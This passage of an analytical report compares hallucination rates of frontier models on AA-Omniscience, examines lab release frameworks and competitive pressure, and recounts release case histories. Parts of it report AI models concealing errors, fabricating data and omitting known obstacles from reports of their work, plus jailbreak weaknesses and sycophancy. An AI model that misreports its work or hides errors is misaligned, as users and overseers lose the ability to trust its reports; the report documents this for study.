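| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | by Jul 2026 | v1, Sep 2026 | ≈59% | 92% | 38% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sep 2026 | v1, Sep 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (max) | Sep 2026 | v1.1, Oct 2026 | – | 50% | – |
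| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | Sep 2026 | v1, Sep 2026 | ≈62% | 54% | 20% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Nov 2026 | v1.1, Nov 2026 | over 65% | 59% | under 21% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | Nov 2026 | v1.1, Nov 2026 | – | 55% | – |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | v1, Nov 2025 | ≈53% | ≈85% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Dec 2025 | v1, Dec 2025 | – | 91% | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | v1, Apr 2026 | 55% | ≈49% | 22% |
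| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Sep 2026 | v1, Sep 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (high) | Sep 2026 | v1.1, Oct 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Oct 2026 | v1.1, Oct 2026 | 58% | 11% | 4–5% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | Oct 2026 | v1.1, Nov 2026 | – | 4% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus | Aug 2025 | v1, Nov 2025 | 36% | ≈49% | 31% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | by Jun 2026 | v1, Jul 2026 | – | ≈36% | – |
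| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (max) | Jun 2026 | v1, Jun 2026 | ≈61% | 55% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (max) | Jun 2026 | v1, Sep 2026 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | v1, Jul 2026 | – | 50% | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sep 2026 | v1, Sep 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | by Sep 2026 | v1.1, Oct 2026 | ≈65% | 50% | 17% |
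| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Nov 2026 | v1.1, Nov 2026 | 79% | ≈57% | 12% |

### Changes in the test itself

The date of a score matters because Artificial Analysis has twice changed the AI model that grades the replies. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it first used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then switched to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. When it announced the August change, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index moved by less than a point.

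Hallucination rates changed more. Claude Fable 5's rate was 55% in June, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and 63.6% in September, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The June scores imply 61 right and 21 wrong answers per hundred questions, and the September scores imply 65 and 22, so its error rate rose by only about one point. The new grader probably accepted some replies that the old one had marked as only partly correct. That left fewer missed questions, so nearly the same number of errors made up a larger share of them.

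When the questions changed in October, Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on version 1 to 4% on version 1.1, although its accuracy fell by only two points. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Correcting faulty questions may have helped Argon most because a model that abstains whenever it is unsure makes few real mistakes, so questions with a wrong official answer can account for much of its measured error. Google may also have altered Argon between its limited release and the later test.

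Chance affects the scores much less than these changes do. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and the scores hardly varied between runs.

### OpenAI

GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy in April 2026, with 57% on the results page for Jackson and colleagues' test. Its index score of 20 implies that it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, which agrees with its reported hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5 had a lower hallucination rate, 81%, but answered 49% of the questions wrongly. Of every hundred questions, GPT-5.5 got 18 more right than GPT-5 and about 12 fewer wrong. However, when it did not have the right answer, it was at least as likely to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

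GPT-5.6 Sol went further in the same direction, with a rate of 92%. It missed about 41 questions in a hundred and gave a wrong answer to 38 of them. The rate fell to 51% in GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by four points, which Artificial Analysis contrasted with models that hallucinate less but lose accuracy. OpenAI had roughly halved its flagship's errors. Greater caution must explain a large part of the drop, because four more right answers per hundred cannot by themselves remove 19 wrong ones, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since accuracy also rose.

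The next flagship reversed part of that improvement. On version 1.1 at the same effort setting, the hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis tested in November. This doesn't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra made more errors. If GPT-6 Astra was as accurate on version 1.1 as on version 1, at 63%, it answered 18.5% of the questions wrongly, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have made fewer errors with an accuracy above about 69%. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so its accuracy was above Opus 5.5's, which was about 65%.

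The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a hallucination rate of 55%. It also scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about software. Artificial Analysis found that it scored lower because it was more likely to leave key facts out of its replies, which the hallucination rate does not count.

### Anthropic

Claude 4.1 Opus topped the first index because it was more cautious than competing models, and Anthropic's models have since improved mainly in knowledge. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, although its index score had improved by seven points.

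Those two changes are compatible. Opus 4.8 scored at most 33 on the index, because Gemini 3.1 Pro led with that score until Fable 5 came out in June. If it did at least as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, which scored 26 in April, its accuracy was between 46% and 51%. Opus 5 would then have given nine or ten more right answers per hundred questions and two or three more wrong ones. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, though perhaps not in medicine or law.

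The trade-off was worse in the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, right and wrong answers each increased by just under two, so the index score did not change. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5, and had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had yet measured.

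Fable 5.2 scored about 24 points higher on the index than Fable 5.1. The switch to version 1.1 cannot plausibly explain this gain, since most scores fell slightly. Fable 5.2's error rate was about 12%, half that of Fable 5.1, but it still guesses more than half the time when it does not know an answer.

Anthropic's newer models may know more partly because they are larger. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and accuracy among models whose size is public, and inferred that Fable 5 could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models. Fable 5's scores also include another model's answers, because its safeguards pass some questions to a fallback model. In June, Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in Fable 5's place.

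### Google

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the test and one of the least cautious. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it scored 13 on the index and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy. Those figures imply about 53 right answers and 40 wrong ones per hundred questions. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that the smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%.

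The improvement came in two steps, the first of which, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got little attention. In April 2026 it had an index score of 33 with 55% accuracy, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, little more than half as many as Gemini 3 Pro. Its accuracy was only slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, at 55% compared with 56% in a list that Artificial Analysis published in March. Google had evidently found a way to make the model abstain on questions it would have got wrong without making it abstain on many it would have got right. This fits the finding of Nguyen and colleagues that models can often detect an unanswerable question but answer it anyway.

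Artificial Analysis measured 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon on version 1. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon gave five fewer right answers per hundred questions and about 14 fewer wrong ones. It lost slightly fewer right answers for each wrong answer avoided than Gemini 3 Pro did with Kalai and colleagues' consistency check on SimpleQA. Argon's index score of 42 was almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 43, but GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers per hundred and about 11 more wrong ones.

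Carbon then recovered the lost knowledge. On version 1.1, it was 10 points more accurate than Argon and gave only two or three more wrong answers per hundred.

News reports give Carbon's hallucination rate as either 4.2% or 11%. The launch article by Artificial Analysis gives 11%, on version 1.1 at high reasoning effort. Its results page lists 4% for Carbon at medium effort, which is probably the source of the lower figure. The 11% figure is better for comparisons with rival models because it comes from the same setting as Carbon's 58% accuracy and its ranking.

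The gap between the two settings also shows that more reasoning can make a model guess more, though it does not always do so. Fable 5.2 gained two points of accuracy between its high and max settings, and its error rate stayed at 12% or 13%.

A model that knows little can get a low hallucination rate by abstaining from almost every question, so a low rate is not impressive by itself. In September the lowest rate on the results page for Jackson and colleagues' test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Google's achievement was to combine a low rate with the accuracy of a leading model.

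### Rivalry and Google's improvement

Google's Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index with fewer than half as many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, and Carbon then took first place on the index. Rivalry therefore does not force labs to accept errors, since a lab can cut them sharply and remain competitive.

It can also remain competitive without doing so. Carbon led for less than two weeks before Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed it a week later. Both models that overtook Carbon guess on more than half of the questions they miss. The three labs face much the same competition, yet their newest models in the table have hallucination rates between 11% and 59%. Something other than the amount of competition must explain most of that difference, possibly training methods, what each lab believes its users want, or Google's concern for the accuracy of its search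 results.

Competition may even have helped reduce errors. Raman and colleagues found that labs improve most in the categories where they are furthest behind, and in late 2025 Google was far behind on hallucination. Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and added it to the Intelligence Index in January 2026, the month before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. By April, xAI had a version of Grok 4.20 with a hallucination rate of 17%, so Google could see that a much lower rate was possible.

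But OpenAI had the same information and released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with rates of 86% and 92%, after the test joined the index. If the ranking pressured OpenAI to reduce guessing, the effect was not visible until September. Google also had only a month to change its training in response to the index, though it had known about the test for longer.

The scores don't show whether these labs' models would have made fewer errors with less competition, because all the models in the table come from a period of intense rivalry and there is no calmer period to compare them with. Error rates fell during that time, so factual accuracy can improve under intense competition. They might have fallen faster if the labs had put less effort into coding and long tasks, or more slowly without rivals pushing them to build larger and more knowledgeable models.

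Results from HLE-Diamond, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, hint that recall has lagged behind reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. The gap could exist because the market rewards reasoning more than recall or because the test's knowledge questions are harder, and a single set of results cannot distinguish these explanations.

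### Errors in conversations and with web search

People often hold long conversations with chatbots that can search the web. *HalluHard* (2026) is closer to this kind of use than AA-Omniscience is. Its 950 conversations cover law, research, medicine and coding, and each has several turns, so a model can build on its own earlier mistake.

Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode hallucinated in around 30% of cases with search. Search removed up to half of Opus 4.5's hallucinations but left far more than a user would expect from a product that looks things up. Some of the remaining errors are hard to catch. On research questions, a reader may have to go through a whole paper to find that it does not support the model's claim about it.

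These percentages are not comparable with the hallucination rates in the table, which cover only the questions a model missed. They also do not show a trend, because both models date from late 2025 and their makers have replaced them several times. *HalluHard* found that how often a model hallucinates depends on its capacity, its reasoning effort, the turn of the conversation and the type of data. Some of these factors have changed a great deal since then. Google's low rate on AA-Omniscience may not carry over to conversations like these, where a model has to get many connected claims right and cannot decline just one question.

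### Chatbots on everyday civic questions

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions were ones that ordinary people might ask, and ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers compared the replies with prepared answers and scored them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

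The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. Most of their mistakes were of kinds that AA-Omniscience is not designed to find. Some gave an old figure or policy as if it were current. Several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied in all four nations, which could mislead people about their rights. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers to the same question were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

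A model that abstains whenever it is unsure could still make these errors. It may be confident in an outdated figure because the figure was once correct, and a rule that holds in England is true but needs that condition stated. Better calibration on obscure facts would do little about either problem. Up-to-date sources and more careful wording would help more, but neither has much effect on a model's place in the rankings discussed here.

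Full Fact used only 22 questions, all on matters of interest to the British public, so its results provide little evidence about error rates in general. The charity plans further assessments over the coming year. If it repeats the same questions on new models, it could show whether the gains on AA-Omniscience carry over to the ordinary questions people ask chatbots.

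## What company documents say about factual error and release

Benchmark scores show how often a released model errs, but not whether the lab considered holding it back for that reason. The labs' published release rules are the most direct public evidence on this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a framework for deciding which risks need action before a model is released. All three frameworks deal with severe or catastrophic harm, so a model can pass them even if it invents book titles and birthdays.

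### Which risks can hold up a release

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of capability that the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and before deploying it OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

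OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Factual error meets the first two criteria but mostly fails the other three. One wrong date is not severe, books and websites contained errors long before chatbots did, and a reader who discovers a mistake can usually correct it. There are exceptions, such as a patient who takes a dose that a chatbot made up. The criteria suit single disasters, but most of the harm from false answers comes from many small losses. If a billion people each asked one factual question a month and 1% of the answers were wrong, there would be ten million false answers a month, few of them severe.

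The 2025 update also moved persuasion out of the framework. OpenAI now deals with it through the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and by limiting political campaigning and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that tests for disinformation risk had gone from mandatory to voluntary. Persuasion was probably the part of the framework most closely related to false statements, although disinformation, unlike hallucination, is deliberate.

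OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework. In a separate May 2026 document on how it complies with Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, assesses the models on the same three categories.

OpenAI may still release a model that reaches one of its thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to passages of the card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Astra was also the first externally released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI released both with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. If factual error were a tracked category, a bad result would probably also lead to extra safeguards,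 such as warnings or restrictions on medical use, rather than a cancelled launch.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover help with making chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers the automation of research. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It says it also considers other risks important and addresses them through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

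Anthropic publishes its main risk assessment, the Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each model release. The report covers all the company's public models, and Anthropic adds a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. A new version that is no more dangerous but makes more factual errors would not trigger a separate analysis.

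Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar focus, addressing "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, which require assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. On its website, Google DeepMind describes the framework as a way to keep its most advanced models "reliable". Factual accuracy is not part of the framework's stated aim, although "reliable" could be read to include it.

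### Why a maximum hallucination rate would be hard to set

Neither OpenAI's post on its framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a maximum hallucination rate for release. Such a limit could easily have perverse effects. Under a 50% limit on AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus would have passed in 2025 with a rate of about 49%, although it answered 31% of the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2 would have failed at about 57%, although it answered only 12% wrongly.

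A limit on the error rate would avoid this problem, but a model could meet it by declining to answer almost every question. The lab would therefore also need a minimum for accuracy, and it would have to choose a version of the test and an effort setting. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% when Artificial Analysis changed the questions, so a 10% limit would have blocked the model's release in September but allowed it in October.

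The frameworks leave out factual error because the labs chose to limit them to the most severe harms, not because of these difficulties. The risks they include are also hard to measure. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry instead ask developers to make a strong argument that a model is safe. A lab could ask for a similar argument about accuracy, for example that a new model makes no more errors on medical and legal questions than the one it replaces. Limiting the frameworks to severe harms is defensible in documents about catastrophe, but it leaves the public without a comparable rule for ordinary mistakes.

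### Clauses about competitors

The frameworks show that labs consider their rivals when they set release standards. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. Before making an adjustment, it would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". If that means more protective than the rival's, OpenAI's minimum safeguards depend on those of the least careful competitor. The third condition gives less protection than it seems to, because once a dangerous system is available, a second may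 add little to the total risk.

Anthropic has gone further in tying its commitments to what rivals do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of its policy, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

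In its current policy, Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, in which no company acting alone can bring about the result they would all prefer. Anthropic says that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone.

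An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model capable enough to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development and deployment as needed. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the size of the leading team's lead also limits how safely it can proceed.

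When the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, Anthropic may also justify releasing a model by arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risk other companies' systems already pose. It calls this a marginal risk analysis. It must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, the benefits of release, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the Risk Report. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to cite competition to justify a release without leaving a record.

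Google made a similar reservation in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025. It wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

These passages are strong evidence that competition can affect release standards, because the companies wrote them about themselves and had little to gain by admitting it. They do not prove that any lab has released a model with weaker safeguards as a result. They also concern catastrophic harm, which limits the comparison with factual error. The least careful lab could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, so one lab's restraint may achieve little. False answers mostly harm users of the model that gave them, so a lab that reduces its errors helps its users whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's argument about collective action therefore gives a lab no reason to neglect accuracy, though the fear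 of losing customers to a faster rival still might.

The lack of a rule on factual error also limits what outsiders can observe. If OpenAI lowered its cybersecurity requirements because of a rival, its own framework would require it to acknowledge the change. It could accept a higher error rate for the same reason without announcing anything, because it has no published requirement to adjust.

### Hallucination in OpenAI's system cards

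A lab can leave factual error out of its release rules and still measure it. System cards show what OpenAI chooses to report when it releases a model:

| Document | Date | Coverage of factual error |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini system card | April 2025 | Shares of right and wrong answers on PersonQA |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | 3 September 2026 | About one page, with one test on cases flagged by users |
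| GPT-6.1 Terra addendum | 26 October 2026 | The same test on cases flagged by users |
| GPT-6.2 system card, safety overview | 17 November 2026 | No main finding on hallucination; one on omitting known obstacles from reports of work |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about one page on hallucinations, about 23 on alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend) and about 27 on how well people can monitor the model. Page counts are a crude measure of priorities, because a simple error rate takes less space to report than a complicated experiment. But OpenAI's 2025 card reported both right and wrong answers, so a reader could work out how often a model abstained or guessed. The hallucination section of the 2026 card lists only one test, and so does OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

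A test based on cases that users flagged has an advantage over a trivia quiz, because it starts from problems that people encountered in practice. But it is also biased, because users can flag only the errors they notice. It therefore misses convincing falsehoods, which are likely to do more harm than obvious ones.

The other bias can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two equally accurate models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and their errors are unrelated. On the questions the first model got wrong, its error rate was 100% by definition, while the second model's would be 10%. The actual effect would be smaller, because real models share many of their errors and running the first model again on the same questions would remove part of the gap. Still, if the flagged conversations come from an older model, an improvement on them is weaker evidence of progress than the same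 improvement on questions chosen in advance.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations. A hallucination rate is of little use without such details, since the instructions, the effort setting and access to web search can each change the rate considerably.

The cards cover some false statements under other headings. The alignment section of the GPT-6 Astra card includes two tests of deception towards users, one about coding and one with a broken search tool. Such tests come close to testing for hallucination, because a model whose search has failed may make up the results. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two weeks after the card came out, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models had concealed errors or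 fabricated data, and explained how it would report later ones. A commitment to report fabrications gives outsiders a record that a benchmark score cannot provide, but it does not limit how many a new model may produce.

The card for GPT-6.2 contains the clearest sign of how OpenAI weighs this kind of problem. Mowshowitz lists the seven main findings from its overview. One is that both models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Another is that their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had worsened in places. OpenAI responded to the jailbreak finding by adjusting the models' refusals of high-risk requests.

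A model that leaves out a known obstacle can mislead a user as badly as one that gets a fact wrong. A programmer, for example, may believe that an unfinished task is complete. OpenAI released its new models knowing that they left out such obstacles more often, just as it had released o3 in 2025 after finding that the model gave about twice as many wrong answers on PersonQA as o1. In both cases, OpenAI evidently judged that the models' other improvements outweighed a measured decline in truthfulness. Neither card attributes that judgement to competition, and a lab without rivals might have made the same one.

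### What the launch announcements emphasize

Companies write system cards for readers who look for risks and launch posts for customers. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* opens by calling the model the "most intelligent and aligned" in the world. It then claims leading results in six fields, including software engineering, science and computer use. It reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test; and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. The word "accuracy" appears once, in praise of how the model uses computers and browsers. The opening gives no figure for factual error.

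OpenAI could have cited GPT-6 Astra's result on AA-Omniscience, where the model made about half as many errors as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company may have left this out because it thought customers cared more about mathematics and hacking, or that the model's 51% hallucination rate would sound bad to anyone who did not know how Artificial Analysis defines the term.

The announcement of GPT-6.2 followed the same pattern. Four of the seven section headings in OpenAI's launch post name capabilities: professional documents, computer use and web design, coding, and cybersecurity. The other three cover the smaller model, safety and alignment, and prices. None of the seven mentions factual accuracy. OpenAI had less to advertise on accuracy this time, since the flagship's hallucination rate had risen from 50% to 59%.

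The results that OpenAI published with the launch were mostly about doing more work for less money. Newsroom America describes these claims:

| Test | Subject | OpenAI's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in several steps | Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific work | Astra 9 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost |
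| Vals Science Index | Biological data and simulated experiments | New high for Astra |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | Sol within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost |
| LifeVal | – | Sol above GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost |

None of these claims is about the rate of factual error. But OpenAI also reported a result on Harvey LAB-AA, the legal benchmark on which Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. A lab has to limit such errors to score well on that test, even if it presents the score as a measure of legal skill. Comparing the number of capability claims with the number of error claims therefore understates how much accuracy contributes to what a lab advertises. Penalizing errors on the tests that labs already want to win may also be one way to make competition reduce them.

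Headline scores can also mislead by combining results from different effort settings. Fortune reported that the GPT-6 Astra scores were, according to a note to the results, "the maximum at any effort". If a lab chose the best accuracy and hallucination figures separately in this way for Gemini 4 Carbon, it could pair the 58% accuracy that Artificial Analysis measured at high effort with the 4% hallucination rate it measured at medium effort. A customer who chose high effort to get that accuracy would get a hallucination rate of 11%.

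Reuel and Hardy told Fortune that a lab can rerun tests under different conditions "in a very tight timeframe" and that this helps its marketing. Improving a score this way is much faster than retraining a model to make fewer errors, so it appeals to a lab that wants to respond quickly to a rival's launch.

### A ranking without a threshold

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking conflicts with the right-or-wrong scoring of most popular benchmarks and gives some credit to hedging.

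But a ranking does not determine how sure a model should be before it answers. The order is the same whether a wrong answer loses 0.04 points or nine, but the break-even confidence is about 4% with the smaller penalty and 90% with the larger. Training with either penalty would be consistent with the ranking, though the smaller one would lead to far more false answers.

A written preference may also have little effect on training. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years after that first version, still gave a wrong answer to 92% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right. If OpenAI published a penalty for wrong answers in each kind of use, as Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics do for tests, readers could check the model's behaviour against the company's own standard.

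### Calls to slow down

In late 2026 the debate about the pace of releases became more public, but it was still about severe risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps his company had taken. He begins with the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. He argues that the size of these dangers depends on how developers build and test a model, and on whether they are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

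On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). When it published version 3.1 of its policy in April, Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it to.

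The pause is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, that competition keeps any lab from stopping while its rivals continue. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only 13 days earlier. But Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in mid-November, so it may have had less to lose from a delay than a lab in third place.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic would pause over factual errors. A delay for security reasons could give its researchers more time to reduce these errors, or the company could move those researchers to security work and leave accuracy unchanged. Labs are evidently willing to accept the commercial cost of a delay when they consider a risk severe enough, but nothing in their published rules indicates that they count false answers among such risks.

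## Case histories of releases under pressure from rivals

A lab's written rules don't reliably show what it will do in the weeks after a rival launches a better model. Several decisions made in that situation have become public since 2023, some through the companies' own statements and others only through leaked memos and anonymous interviews. The cases include products that went wrong soon after launch and models that labs held back.

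### Google's first answers to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reports that Google responded with a "code red", an internal order to put one goal ahead of other work. In February 2023, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In Google's demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although astronomers had taken one with another telescope in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

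Anyone could have checked Bard's claim about the telescope in minutes, so the mistake is better evidence of careless marketing than of hurried model testing. Bard was not yet open to the public. Google said the error showed the need for rigorous testing, and it gave Bard to outside testers before releasing it to users in March. The fall in the share price suggests that one false answer can cost a company a great deal, but investors may have been reacting as much to Microsoft's progress as to the error.

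In May 2024 Google launched AI Overviews, generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. By then people could get direct answers from ChatGPT and other chatbots instead of a list of links. Google had tested the feature on volunteers for about a year, but within days of the launch users were sharing absurd results. The best known was advice to put glue on pizza, which came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Google kept the feature but limited its use of satire and forum posts. A year of trials had not prevented these errors, many of which appeared only in response to unusual questions, so lack of time cannot be the whole explanation.

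Too much caution can also produce falsehoods. Kahn and colleagues recount that Google tried to make its Gemini model less likely to produce toxic images, and that the model released in early 2024 drew Vikings and Nazis as Black.

Despite this history, Google released Gemini 3 across many of its products on the first day in November 2025, including what it called its fastest deployment yet into Search (Fortune, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro was among the least cautious models on AA-Omniscience, though a model that can read search results should make fewer errors than one answering from memory.

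### Shorter safety tests at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper's information came from eight people familiar with the testing and that the tests had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called this "reckless".

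The reported cause was general pressure from Google, Meta and xAI rather than a particular launch. The testers worried about severe misuse, such as help with making biological weapons. When a journalist later asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it had updated four days after the report came out.

Eight people who agree are hard to dismiss, although staff who dislike a change are also the most likely to talk to a journalist about it. The comparison with GPT-4 may overstate how much care was lost, because GPT-4 was a larger step than many later models and testers can reuse tests they have already built. But the pace of releases by itself leaves less time for testing. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 on 12 November, 97 days later. GPT-5.2 followed 29 days after that. A lab releasing models at this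 rate could test each one for six months only by having several finished models waiting for release at once. If rivalry sets the pace, it shortens testing even if nobody at the lab decides to skip a test.

Even with shorter tests, OpenAI learned how often its models made factual errors. When it released o3 later that April, it already knew that the error rate on PersonQA had gone up. With more time, it might have been able to reduce that rate.

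### The GPT-4o update

Two weeks after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which many people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what followed and doesn't mention any rival. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the previous year.

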